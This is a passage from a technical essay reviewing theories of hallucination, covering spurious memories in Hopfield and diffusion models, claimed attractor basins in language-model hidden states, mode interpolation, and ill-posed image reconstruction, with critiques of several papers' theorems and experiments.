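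An ideal model would still reproduce only its training images, because almost no noise is left at the end of generation. Real models have limited capacity and learn imperfectly, so the theory doesn't guarantee what they will do. Pham and colleagues therefore trained models on four standard image datasets, using 38 training-set sizes for each, from two images up to the full dataset. They generated four times as many images as each model had trained on and sorted them into three groups:

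- Memorised images nearly match a training image.
- Spurious images match no training image but nearly match another generated image.
- Generalised images match neither.

The second group takes repetition as a sign of a basin. If a model keeps producing the same new image from different random noise, something must be drawing the process towards it.

The models mostly copied training images when the training set was small and mostly produced new images when it was large. Spurious images were most common at intermediate sizes, as the theory predicts. Larger networks needed larger training sets to make this transition, which fits the idea that they can store more memories.

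The researchers also estimated the size of each image's basin by measuring how much noise they could add with the model still recovering the image. Memorised images had the largest basins at first, followed by spurious ones, while generalised images had almost none. In a simple test with training points on a circle, a model trained on two points memorised both. Spurious minima appeared with nine training points, and with 1,000 the low-energy region was a nearly flat ring.

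One spurious image showed a shirt with a single sleeve, although the training shirts had either two sleeves or none. This is close to what people mean by an image hallucination. Another showed an aeroplane with a larger wing than those in its nearest training images, which could be a valid picture of a plane. The sorting method tests only whether an image is new and repeated, so it can't distinguish malformed images from valid new ones. It would also miss a malformed image that the model produced only once, for example by interpolating between two kinds of valid image.

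Pham does not claim that spurious states cause generalisation, or that they are mixtures like the majority vote. The thesis also examines a few hand-picked images from the large image generator Stable Diffusion. The energy curved most sharply around a copied image, less around possible spurious ones, and least around a new one. This matches the results from the smaller models, but there are too few examples to estimate how common spurious states are.

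### When the blend is right

The thesis treats spurious states as an early sign of creativity, and older work on memory networks supports the view that some of them can be useful. If the stored patterns are noisy examples of the same thing, a spurious state that combines them by majority vote can be more accurate than any single example.

Suppose each example matches a hidden true pattern on 80% of its units, with independent errors. The majority vote of three examples matches the true pattern on about 90% of units, and the vote of five on about 94%. The same voting operation produced a false memory when the three patterns were unrelated. Whether the result is an error depends on how the patterns are related, which can't be determined from the shape of the energy around it.

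Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming*, study networks that store many such examples from several classes. With enough examples, the minima for one class merge into a wide basin around the true pattern, which the network never stored. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) describes a similar effect, in which a network loses many individual patterns but forms one strong "prototype" that represents them. The network can then represent far more examples than its normal capacity would allow.

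### Removing false memories

Hopfield and colleagues proposed in 1983 that a network could "unlearn" a spurious state by settling into it and then slightly weakening the connections that keep the network there.

In the eight-unit example, subtracting 0.2s_i s_j from each weight, where s is the majority state, makes that mixture unstable. Its weakest fields, measured in the direction of their units, change from 1 to −0.4, so those units now flip. The mixture's energy rises from −12 to −6.4, while the energy of each stored pattern rises only from −20 to −19.2, and all three patterns remain stable. But reversing the signs of A, B or C gives another mixture, and those mixtures remain stable after this step. A network with many patterns would need a great many steps to remove its mixtures.

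Agliari and colleagues analyse a refined version of unlearning that also strengthens the real memories. With enough unlearning, the storage limit rises from 0.14N to N patterns. When the patterns are examples from several classes, unlearning first separates the classes, which removes harmful mixtures. If it continues too long, it also breaks up the useful basins within each class, and the network then recalls only individual training examples.

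They also show that the resulting weights minimise a squared error with a penalty on large weights. More unlearning corresponds to a weaker penalty. This loss is convex, so it has no spurious minima. With a strong penalty, however, the best weights are close to those of Hebb's rule, and the finished network still has mixtures. Training can therefore reach the global minimum of its loss and still leave false memories in the energy landscape.

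*Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories* finds that mixtures can also vanish when units have graded outputs instead of two values. This depends on how steeply the units respond to their input, since Gayrard notes that the minima of graded networks coincide with those of binary ones when the response is very steep.

*Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025) studies networks in which each unit is a direction in space instead of a sign. Networks that started at a mixture of three stored patterns always ended in one of the three. When they started from a damaged copy of the mixture, the first update moved them towards the mixture, but later updates moved them away. A network that stopped after one step could therefore have returned something close to a mixture, even though no mixture was stable. But capacity was lower, with a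 critical load of about 0.009 for 16-dimensional units, compared with about 0.14 for binary units.

### Attention as one step of recall

The strongest formal link between memory networks and language models is attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2021 that it has the same form as one update of a modern Hopfield network. For memories ξ^μ and a state x made of real numbers, that update is

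x_new = Σ_μ p_μ ξ^μ, where p_μ is proportional to exp(β ξ^μ·x).

The new state is an average of the memories, weighted toward those most similar to the old state. In attention, a vector called the query corresponds to x. The model compares it with a key for each token and averages the tokens' values using the same kind of weights. The two formulas match exactly if the keys and the values are both equal to the memories.

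Modern Hopfield networks can also settle into averages of their memories. For example, if the memories are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the query is (0.6, 0.4), one update with β = 10 gives about (0.88, 0.12), and a second gives (0.9995, 0.0005), which is almost exactly the first memory. With β = 1, the first update gives (0.55, 0.45), and further updates approach (0.5, 0.5), a blend of both memories.

A transformer layer performs only one such update. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) show in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* that stopping after one update can be right. They trained small transformers on prompts of clean data points followed by one noisy point, whose original value the model had to estimate. The trained attention layer performed approximately one step of gradient descent on an energy whose memories were the clean points in the prompt.

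That single step gave close to the best possible estimate. Repeating it could make the estimate worse, because the state could drift to a distant minimum and lose the information in the noisy point. Good performance on this task therefore depends on the network not settling into a minimum. Smart and colleagues leave open whether several layers could act as several steps of the same process.

This match does not show that a language model settles into stored false facts. The memories in the formula are the tokens of the current prompt, so the energy landscape changes with every prompt. If a model gives the same wrong birthday for someone in answer to many different prompts, the error would have to come from the weights. The forgetting that Zucchet and colleagues observed also seemed to happen in the layers that store facts, not in attention.

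The next layer also doesn't continue the same descent. It normally has different weights, and other operations change the state in between, so each attention step belongs to a different energy landscape. In most transformers the keys and values also differ, so the match with the memory network is no longer exact. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* points out that we have no reason to expect a generic network's computation to follow the gradient of any energy.

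However, basins can exist without an energy function, and the thesis reports them in small language models that generate text by diffusion. To show them in an ordinary language model, researchers would need to disturb its hidden states in many ways and find that they still converge on the same false answer.

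## Attractor regions in a language model's hidden states

*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) argues that ordinary language models have basins in their hidden states. In this account, a model hallucinates when its hidden state comes too close to a default state and later layers pull it closer, until the question hardly affects the output. The paper proves that a state can't escape under these conditions, but the proof assumes that later layers pull it closer. The experiments mostly show that true and false answers have different hidden states, which could happen without any pull.

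### A path through the layers

A language model has a hidden state for every token at each layer. The last token's state matters most here, because the model predicts the next token from it. At layer ℓ this state is h_ℓ, and the function f_ℓ turns it into h_{ℓ+1}. The successive states form a trajectory through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Cherukuri and Varshney propose finding the default state by running the model on 1,000 prompts that carry almost no information, such as "The" or "Hello", and averaging the hidden states at each layer. They call each layer's average its reference state, μ_ℓ. A hallucination basin is a ball of radius r around the reference state, so its centre changes from layer to layer.

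A layer is contractive on the ball if, for some α less than 1,

‖f_ℓ(h) − μ_{ℓ+1}‖ ≤ α‖h − μ_ℓ‖

for every state h in the ball. The trapping theorem concerns a block of consecutive layers that are all contractive with the same α. If a state is in the ball at the start of the block, its distance from the reference state after k layers is at most αᵏr.

The proof is by induction. The bound holds at k = 0 because the state starts in the ball. If it holds after k layers, the state is still in the ball, so the next layer multiplies its distance by at most α, and the bound holds after k + 1 layers. With α = 0.8, ten layers shrink the distance to at most 11% of r. If questions about two different people both led to hidden states in the ball, those states would end up nearly the same, and so would the model's answers.

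It is hard to see how this would produce a typical hallucination. A state close to the average for "The" and "Hello" should lead to words that could follow those prompts. When asked for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 answered with a date, so its state still held information about the kind of answer required. Cherukuri and Varshney also describe a version in which states gather around a surface and can still move along it. A state could then lose the information about who the person is but keep the information that the answer should be a date. They didn't look for such a surface in their experiments.

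### What the theorem takes for granted

To apply the theorem to a real model, we would need to measure α at many points in the ball, over several consecutive layers. We would also need to check that the model's hidden states enter the ball when it hallucinates and stay out when it answers correctly.

Cherukuri and Varshney give an argument for why layers should contract. When a prompt is uninformative, they say, attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens and adds little. Layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size, then shrinks any differences. Their proof sets

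α = L(1 + A + F),

where L, A and F are the largest factors by which normalisation, attention and the feed-forward part can stretch a difference between two states. They assume that L is less than 1 and conclude that α can be too. This doesn't follow. If L = 0.9 and A = F = 0.2, then α = 1.26. They suggest choosing a small enough ball, but a layer that stretches differences at the centre of a ball will do so however small the ball is.

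The proof also assumes that normalisation acts on the running sum of all the layers' outputs. But Llama and Qwen models normalise only the input to each attention and feed-forward part, then add that part's output to the running sum, which they leave unnormalised.

Another of their arguments uses the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. They treat a reference state as attracting if all the eigenvalues of this matrix are smaller than 1 in magnitude. But a matrix can meet this condition and still lengthen a vector. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. Applying the same matrix repeatedly would eventually shrink every vector, but each layer of a transformer has different weights.

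In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the full set of Jacobian eigenvalues in three large language models. They found that the Jacobians of the early layers are non-normal, so they can stretch vectors even when their eigenvalues are small. Those of the late layers are nearly symmetric, so their eigenvalues are a better guide to how much they stretch vectors.

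*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) measured stretching directly in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and found similar results in one with 3.8 billion. At every layer, both attention and the feed-forward part could stretch some small disturbances. A disturbance to a token's hidden state grew quickly over the first few layers, stayed roughly constant through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. Attention was uneven, with entropy between 0.4 and 0.8 of the maximum.

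Jaca and colleagues did not take these measurements at a reference state, so some local contraction is still possible there. The theorem requires the kind of shrinking seen in the last layers, but they attribute it to the model settling on its next token, which should happen for correct answers as well.

### Separating true answers from false ones

Cherukuri and Varshney tested six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks: HaluEval (questions and summaries), MuSiQue (multi-step questions), FEVER (claims to verify), and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For each benchmark, they separately averaged the hidden states of true and false examples, then scored new examples by their relative distance from the two averages. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer.

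| Model | MuSiQue | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries | FEVER | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 0.70 | – | – | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.57 | – | – | 0.94 |

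The averages come from labelled examples, not from uninformative prompts, so these scores don't show whether false answers approach the reference state. They don't show attraction either. If the layers changed nothing, and false answers lay near 0 on some axis and true ones near 10, the AUROC would be 1.0 at every layer, yet a state pushed from 0 to 1 would stay at 1 rather than return to 0. Cherukuri and Varshney still record a basin exactly when this score and a second distance-based score both exceed 0.7.

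The perfect scores may come from differences in how the dataset answers are written. The prompts for MuSiQue and for the HaluEval questions already contain an answer from the dataset, so the model reads an answer instead of producing its own. If the false answers tended to be full sentences and the true ones just names, the last token could be enough to tell them apart. The three models with perfect scores on MuSiQue reached them at layer 1 or layer 3, where a model has done very little of the processing that a multi-step question requires.

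MuSiQue prompts also begin with paragraphs of context, and the researchers cut every text to 512 tokens. Common software removes the end of a long text by default. If that happened here, many prompts would have lost the question and answer, and the separation would have to come from the context.

The theory attributes the geometry to the task. Questions with one right answer should produce separate clusters, while misconceptions should produce overlapping ones because the model retrieves them as confidently as facts. The four smaller models fit this pattern, but the two larger ones reverse it, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.70 on HaluEval questions and 0.94 on TruthfulQA. These runs used only 1,000 examples, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama-3.1 on HaluEval is 0.50 to 0.73. Even its upper end is far below the 0.98 of the smaller Llama models. In their discussion, Cherukuri and Varshney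 describe the TruthfulQA scores as close to 0.5 for all models, although they report none below 0.59.

These objections would apply less to a signal that carried over from one dataset to another. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) cites earlier work that finds such a signal in how the hidden state moves from layer to layer, but argues that this motion alone doesn't determine what the model is computing.

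### Flaws in the supporting theorems

Cherukuri and Varshney also compare how widely the hidden states scatter, dividing the variance for true answers by the variance for false ones. One of their theorems puts a lower limit on this ratio,

ratio ≥ C log₂(n + 1),

where n is the number of valid answers and C is a constant. The limit rises with n, but the measured ratio falls. For Llama-3.2 1B, it was 10.0 on MuSiQue and 4.55 on HaluEval questions, where n is 1. On summaries, where n is enormous, it was 1.45.

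Suppose an article has 1,023 valid summaries. The limit is then 10C, so C can't be more than 0.145. Even with the largest possible C, the theorem guarantees only that the ratio for single-answer questions is at least 0.145, so it gives no reason to expect 4.55 or 10. C could differ between tasks, but then the number of valid answers would no longer determine the geometry. The paper also argues informally that when many answers are valid, true and false ones both scatter widely, so the ratio should be close to 1. This is the opposite of what the theorem suggests, but it fits the data better.

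Another result, the separation lemma, is meant to show that correct answers rarely enter a basin. It states that if their average distance from the basin's centre is at least D, the chance that a correct answer is within r of the centre is at most r/D. The proof relies on Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, but not how often it can be small. Suppose that 90% of correct answers are at distance 0 and 10% are at distance 10. The average distance is 1, so by the lemma at most 50% should be within 0.5 of the centre, but 90% are.

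For misconceptions, Cherukuri and Varshney divide the false answers into several basins by assigning each hidden state to the nearest of several centres. This method can divide any set of points, including the hidden states of correct answers. They also place each misconception at a local minimum of the loss landscape, located at some hidden state. This confuses the model's parameters with its hidden states.

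### Steering towards false answers

To test for causation, Cherukuri and Varshney added a vector to the hidden state while the model generated text. The vector points from the average hidden state for true answers to the average for false ones. They report that adding it raised the estimated probability of hallucination. As controls, they used a random vector and one perpendicular to the original.

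The estimate came from a classifier trained to tell the two clusters apart, so pushing a state from one cluster towards the other would raise the classifier's score almost by definition, whether or not the text became less accurate. The random control is also easy to beat, because a random push hardly changes the score. Llama-3.2 1B's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, and in a space that large the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 0.02.

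The test used only five prompts. The paper's method for reducing hallucinations, which pushes states in the opposite direction, relies on the same classifier. Independent grading of the generated text would be much better evidence that steering changes how often the model is wrong. Even that would show only that the direction matters, not that there is an attractor, which would have to keep drawing the state in after the push ends.

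### Disturbing a state to see if it returns

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) comes closer to testing for attractors. It reports moving the hidden state to new positions at different layers and following it from there. The state tended to come back towards its usual path after a move in the middle layers, but it often ended up far away after other moves, including those at the second-to-last layer. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a vector added to the hidden state faded over the following layers.

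These experiments disturb a model's hidden state during ordinary processing, and the state returns to the path it was on, which may well lead to the right answer. Recovery before a false answer is therefore little evidence that attractors explain hallucinations, unless the state recovers less well before a correct answer.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) compares the two directions. The experiment sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 27 prompts, the model was right at least twice and wrong at least twice. For example, it was right about the capital of Myanmar (Naypyidaw) three times and wrong 17 times, with answers such as Yangon.

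Akarlar then copied the hidden state at one layer from a wrong run into a right run of the same prompt, and vice versa. At the most effective layer for each direction, a state from a wrong run turned 87.5% of right runs wrong, while a state from a right run corrected only 33.3% of wrong runs. Each figure comes from 24 trials. Akarlar concludes that hallucinations occupy basins that are easy to enter and hard to leave.

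Akarlar compares the 87.5% with the rate of right answers, but the relevant baseline is the rate of wrong ones. When Akarlar sampled new answers without copying any states, only 10.4% were right. If most of the others were wrong, a wrong answer was already the usual outcome, and almost any disturbance might have made a right run end in one. Copying a state from one right run into another would be a useful control.

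A wrong run might also be hard to correct for a simpler reason. Once the model has written "Yangon", that word is part of its input at every later step, and the model may continue from it even if its hidden states contain no basin. Akarlar acknowledges that the experiment measures the consequences of the first different token, not what caused it.

### Phantom minima in chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2026) treats this process as a kind of descent through a space called CoT-Space. Each point in the space is a question together with the steps written so far, and each new step should move the chain closer to a solution. An appendix suggests that a model hallucinates when its chain gets trapped in a "phantom minimum", where the reasoning is coherent but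 the conclusion is false.

Such chains are easy to find. For example, if a model writes that 17 × 6 = 112 and then correctly subtracts 12, it gets 100 instead of 90. Nothing in the subtraction reveals the earlier mistake.

However, the paper's definitions rule out phantom minima. Gan and colleagues define a reasoning loss that increases with the number of steps from the current chain to the nearest correct solution that continues it. If that solution is five steps away, writing the first of those steps leaves four, so some next step always lowers the loss until the problem is solved. If no correct solution continues the chain, as might happen after an arithmetic mistake, the loss is undefined. The loss doesn't depend on coherence, so there is no reason to expect a coherent but false chain to have a low loss.

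A different loss that rewarded coherence could have phantom minima, but researchers would have to measure that loss and show that chains get stuck in the minima. The paper's experiments are about reasoning length. For example, models settled on longer chains for harder mathematics problems, and larger models settled on shorter ones. None of the experiments measures hallucination, so "phantom minimum" is so far a new term for a known failure rather than a tested explanation of it.

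### Concepts that appear in noise

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) also study what models do with uninformative inputs, but they look for concepts instead of a reference state. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of relatively few directions from a very large set. Researchers treat each direction as a concept and interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

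In the first experiment, they gave 1.3 million images of random noise to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and trained autoencoders on the resulting hidden states. They then checked which of 50,000 real photographs activated each concept the autoencoders had found. Many concepts matched a coherent theme, such as sharks, elephants or jack-o'-lanterns. Adding the directions for some of these concepts to the hidden states of unrelated images changed CLIP's label to match the concept.

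For text, Suresh and colleagues shuffled the words of the input to Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters. The average number of active concepts rose from about 68 to 149 at layer 9 but hardly changed in the first three layers. When they shuffled blocks of 30 words instead, the layer 9 average rose only to 71. They conclude that the model imposes more structure as its input becomes less orderly. Another possible explanation is that an autoencoder trained on normal text needs more concepts to describe hidden states unlike those it was trained on.

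Either way, the result fits poorly with a collapse towards a single default state. If disordered input drew hidden states towards one point, we might expect fewer active concepts, or the same few every time. (Uninformative prompts always have an average hidden state, even if the individual states are scattered widely around it.)

The last experiment concerns hallucination more directly, and shows that some of the risk is detectable before the model writes anything. Gemma 2B summarised 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for content that the article didn't support. The concepts active at layer 11 as Gemma read an article explained about 27% of the variation in these scores on articles held out for testing. They also predicted with 73% accuracy whether a score would be above the median, compared with 50% for guessing.

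Suresh and colleagues then switched off the ten concepts most closely linked to high scores. For the 252 summaries with the worst scores, the average fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Part of this drop may be regression to the mean, because summaries selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average after any change to the text. Switching off ten random concepts would show how large this effect is. An average of 0.72 on the worst summaries suggests that the method is not ready for deployment, although Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an article from the institute where the research took place, presents it as ready.

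### Telling an attractor from a cluster

A proper test for an attractor would use false answers that the model produces itself. Researchers could take a question that a model consistently gets wrong, stop just before the first token of the answer, and perturb the hidden state at a middle layer in many directions. If the false answer is an attractor, the perturbed states should move closer together over the remaining layers and still lead to that answer. If researchers stopped later, the model could simply be continuing the answer it had already begun.

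Running the same test on correct answers, matched for confidence and length, would show whether false answers behave differently. If the states for both kinds of answer recover equally well, the model is stable in general, which doesn't explain why it gets a particular question wrong. If the disturbed states stay as far apart as they started, the false answers form a cluster that doesn't attract nearby states.

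Researchers could also test for a basin by asking the same question in different ways. In a real basin, hidden states that start far apart should end up close together, and the model should give the same false answer each time. For the trapping theorem to explain that answer, the states would also have to approach the reference state obtained from uninformative prompts, and the layers along the way would have to contract towards it.

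## Smooth networks and the gaps between valid outputs

A network can produce invalid outputs without any attractor. If the valid outputs form separate groups and the network's output varies smoothly with its input, some outputs must fall in the gaps between them. This follows from a theorem about continuous functions. Experiments have found such errors in image generators, but the theorem doesn't give the rate of these errors, and most of the argument fails for language models, which choose between discrete tokens.

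### Why a continuous function must cross the gap

Suppose a generator g turns a random input z into an output g(z), and the valid outputs form two closed sets, A and B, that don't overlap. If g is continuous, its inputs form a connected region, and some of its outputs fall in A and others in B, then at least one input gives an invalid output. As the input moves along a path from one that gives an output in A to one that gives an output in B, the output changes continuously, so it must pass through points in neither set. Nearby inputs also give invalid outputs, so if z follows a normal distribution, the chance of an invalid output is above zero.

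That chance can be tiny. Suppose only −1 and +1 are valid, and z follows a standard normal distribution. A network with two ReLU units can compute

g(z) = ReLU(kz + 1) − ReLU(kz − 1) − 1,

which is −1 when z is below −1/k, +1 when z is above 1/k, and a line of slope k in between. With k = 10, about 8% of outputs fall in the gap. With k = 1,000, only about 0.08% do. The slope k is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

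Fall, Diop and Daoudi (2026), in *Morphological Flow Matching*, show the effect in generators that produce a sample in a single step. The data formed eight separate clusters in the plane. Three generators with continuous maps produced trails of points connecting the clusters, while a fourth, whose map could be discontinuous, kept the clusters separate.

Diffusion models instead remove noise over many steps. If each step is continuous, so is the whole process, even when it adds fresh noise, because we can treat all the noise as one long input. But the stretching multiplies across steps, so a thousand steps that each stretch distances by 1% stretch them about 21,000-fold overall, which can leave almost no outputs in the gap.

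### Mode interpolation

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini et al., 2024) studied how often real diffusion models produce samples in the gap between valid outputs. A mode is a peak in the data distribution, and mode interpolation means generating samples between two modes, where there is essentially no data.

In the simplest experiment, the data were 50,000 numbers from three narrow normal distributions centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers trained a diffusion model with 1,000 denoising steps and drew 100 million samples from it. Some of them fell between neighbouring modes, where there was no training data.

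They attribute this to the network's approximation of the score, the gradient of the log of the probability density. The score points towards more probable values, and a diffusion model follows a learned version of it while removing noise. Near the end of the process, the true score is about −189 at 1.49 and +189 at 1.51, so it pushes samples strongly away from the midpoint. The network learned a smoother curve with a weaker push, which left some samples near the midpoint.

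When Aithal and colleagues used the true score instead of the network's, they saw no interpolated samples. The true score is steep but still continuous, so the errors they observed come from the network's poor approximation of it rather than from continuity alone.

The effect of distance supports this reading. When the researchers moved the third mode from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. In the ReLU example, by contrast, doubling the distance between the valid outputs at a fixed slope would roughly double the share of outputs in the gap. The rate of mode interpolation therefore depends on details of the learned score that the topological theorem leaves out. The rate also fell with more training data and more denoising steps. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 modes, interpolation occurred only between nearest neighbours.

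The evidence from images is less direct. In one dataset, each image had three columns, which could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon respectively. About 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice, which never happened in the data. Aithal and colleagues argue, based on a two-dimensional plot of the network's hidden states, that the interpolation took place in its internal representation. A model they trained on 5,000 photographs of hands also generated some hands with missing or extra fingers. They explain these hands by analogy with the repeated shapes, but don't identify two valid hands that a six-fingered one lies between.

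They also propose a detector that uses the diffusion model's prediction of the finished image at each step. This prediction usually settles down for valid samples but keeps changing for hallucinated ones, so the detector rejects samples whose predictions vary a lot over a chosen range of steps.

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three modes on a line | 95% | 98% |
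| Grid of 25 modes | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The hands result comes from 128 images that the researchers labelled by eye, 40 of which had the wrong number of fingers. At these rates, filtering would cut the share of bad hands from 31% to about 10%, but it would also discard about 17 good ones.

### Does smoothness cause the errors?

*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by changing how smooth the learned score was. Stronger penalties on large weights and smaller training sets both made the score smoother and led to more samples between modes. On the hands dataset, the error in the score explained 44% of the variation in hallucinations. A training method that discourages smooth scores cut hallucinations by up to about 25%. This supports a causal role for smoothness,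 but most of the hallucinations remained.

Their theorem adds less than the experiments. For a point at distance δ from a dense region of the data, it puts a lower limit on the model's density:

p(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2).

Here C is the lowest density on the region's boundary, S is an upper bound on the size of the score, and L is the score's Lipschitz constant. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the lower limit on the density. But if S bounds the score everywhere, the density can't fall faster than exp(−Sδ), so the term with L only weakens the result. The limit can also be so small that nobody would ever see the errors it guarantees. In the three-mode experiment, the true score stays below 200 between neighbouring modes. The midpoint is 0.2 beyond the six-standard-deviation boundary that Aithal and colleagues used, so the limit there is C times exp(−40), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times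 C.

*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also accepts the smoothing explanation and tries to correct the score between modes. But removing all interpolation may be undesirable. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) argues that the same smoothing lets these models generate new images instead of copying their training data. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some interpolations are valid and even wanted, such as new combinations of attributes.

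In *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2026), the philosopher Charles Rathkopf objects to defining hallucination by distance from the data. In science, a sample between known modes may be an error or a discovery, and a filter like the one above would remove both. Rathkopf would instead ask whether the output misrepresents the thing under study. This seems right for a protein structure, where the training data are only a sample of what exists, but it matters less for the three-mode experiment, where the researchers chose the true distribution.

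### Valid parts in invalid combinations

*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for some image errors. Image generators often draw clear letters that don't spell anything. According to the paper, the network works out each symbol mostly from that symbol's part of the noisy image and largely ignores the rest.

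In one test, models were trained on images of parentheses in which the left and right kinds each appeared an even number of times. With 16 parentheses, about half of the generated images broke the rule, the same as random choice. In another test, each training image contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. Random digits satisfy this rule 6.7% of the time. A U-Net, a common type of image network, followed it in 20.6% of its images, and a transformer in about 90%. But nearly all of the transformer's valid images repeated combinations from its training data, and fewer than 0.5% of either model's images showed a new valid combination.

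A small example shows why such rules are hard to learn. Suppose a list has three entries, each +1 or −1, and their product must be +1. There are four valid lists: (+,+,+), (+,−,−), (−,+,−) and (−,−,+). Any two entries are statistically independent, so the rule can't be found by looking at pairs. A model that generates each entry independently gets every entry's frequency right but breaks the rule half the time.

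Lu and colleagues prove that training can favour this solution. For a network with one hidden layer and data of this kind, gradient descent with infinitely small steps cannot leave the set of parameters where each output depends only on its own input. They also prove that small random starting weights bring the network close to this set early in training. A network that is close to the set but not in it can eventually escape, so the problem resembles the plateaus in the biography experiments more than a spurious minimum. But in most of the experiments, the models that improved did so largely by memorising their training images.

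The two explanations fit different errors. A sample at 1.5 is not a valid part of any output, whereas a misspelled word is made of valid letters. The repeated shapes are harder to explain by independent generation, because filling each column separately with its own shape or leaving it blank would always give a valid image.

### When the best estimate is never true

Some training objectives favour the gap even when the network is perfect. Suppose the truth is −1 or +1 with equal chance, and a model has to give a single number, a. Its expected squared error is

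½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1.

The best answer is 0, which has an expected error of 1 even though it is never correct. Answering +1 is correct half the time but has an expected error of 2.

In *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) generalise this example. They suppose that a hidden state, such as "cat" or "dog", determines which kind of output is appropriate. An estimate counts as a hallucination if its probability density is at most some threshold δ under every state. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average over all states, and they prove that for infinitely many distributions this average is a hallucination. Estimates close enough to it can be hallucinations too, so small improvements in training would not help.

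They also give a lower bound on the probability of hallucination. Let state i have probability p_i and average output μ_i. The bound treats each μ_i as a random draw and assumes that the draws are independent and all have the same expected value, μ₀. Write σ_i for the variance of μ_i, and r for a radius around each μ_i large enough to contain all outputs with density above δ. The bound is

P(hallucination) > Π P_i K_i,

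where K_i = σ_i² / E[(μ_i − μ₀)⁴] and P_i is the largest value of

(1 − 1/α²)(1 − (αd + r)²/σ_i)², with d² = Σ p_j² σ_j,

over all α > 1 for which (αd + r)² is at most σ_i. Such an α must exist for every state, which requires the averages to be spread out widely compared with r.

Liu and colleagues describe the bound as relatively loose. With two equally likely states, normally distributed averages of variance 1, and a negligible r, the bound is about 0.009%, but the true probability is close to 100% because the estimate is halfway between two different averages. With ten such states, the bound falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof also multiplies probabilities as if the events were independent, a step that needs further justification because the estimate is itself an average of the μ_i. The probability is taken over random draws of the averages, so it does not measure how often a model errs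 on a fixed question.

Liu and colleagues cite mode interpolation as support, but the true score undermines this connection. The best denoiser under squared error also predicts an average at each step. If x is the truth (−1 or +1) plus normal noise of standard deviation s, that average is tanh(x/s²). For x = 0.5, it is 0.46 when s = 1 but almost exactly 1 when s = 0.3. As the noise disappears, the average moves to one of the valid answers. The best denoiser, applied repeatedly, can therefore generate valid samples even though its first prediction lies in the gap.

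### Two images with nearly the same measurement

A medical scanner takes measurements, and software reconstructs an image from them. When different images could have produced the same measurements, no reconstruction method can always be right, whether or not it uses a neural network.

Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two neighbouring pixels. Healthy tissue, (1, 1), and a bright spot, (2, 0), both give a measurement of 2. Their difference, (1, −1), belongs to the kernel of the measurement, the set of changes to the image that don't affect the measurement. Software that reconstructs the spot correctly will also show a spot in the healthy patient. If it returns the healthy image, it misses the real spot. It could return the average, (1.5, 0.5), but that matches neither patient, which is the same problem as in the ±1 example.

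Suppose the scanner also takes a second measurement, equal to 0.01 times the difference between the pixels. The healthy image then gives (2, 0) and the spot gives (2, 0.02), so software could in principle recover both. But the measurements are only 0.02 apart and the images are about 1.41 apart, so software that recovers both must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 71. If measurement noise can be as large as 0.02, a healthy patient can produce exactly the measurement that the software reads as a spot.

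*The Troublesome Kernel* (2025) develops this argument for any reconstruction method. A method that performs too well on one image can wrongly transfer details from it to another, and one that performs too well on two or more can hallucinate or become unstable. When these failures occur, they are not rare, and standard training may encourage them. The results also apply when no two images give identical measurements but some give nearly identical ones.

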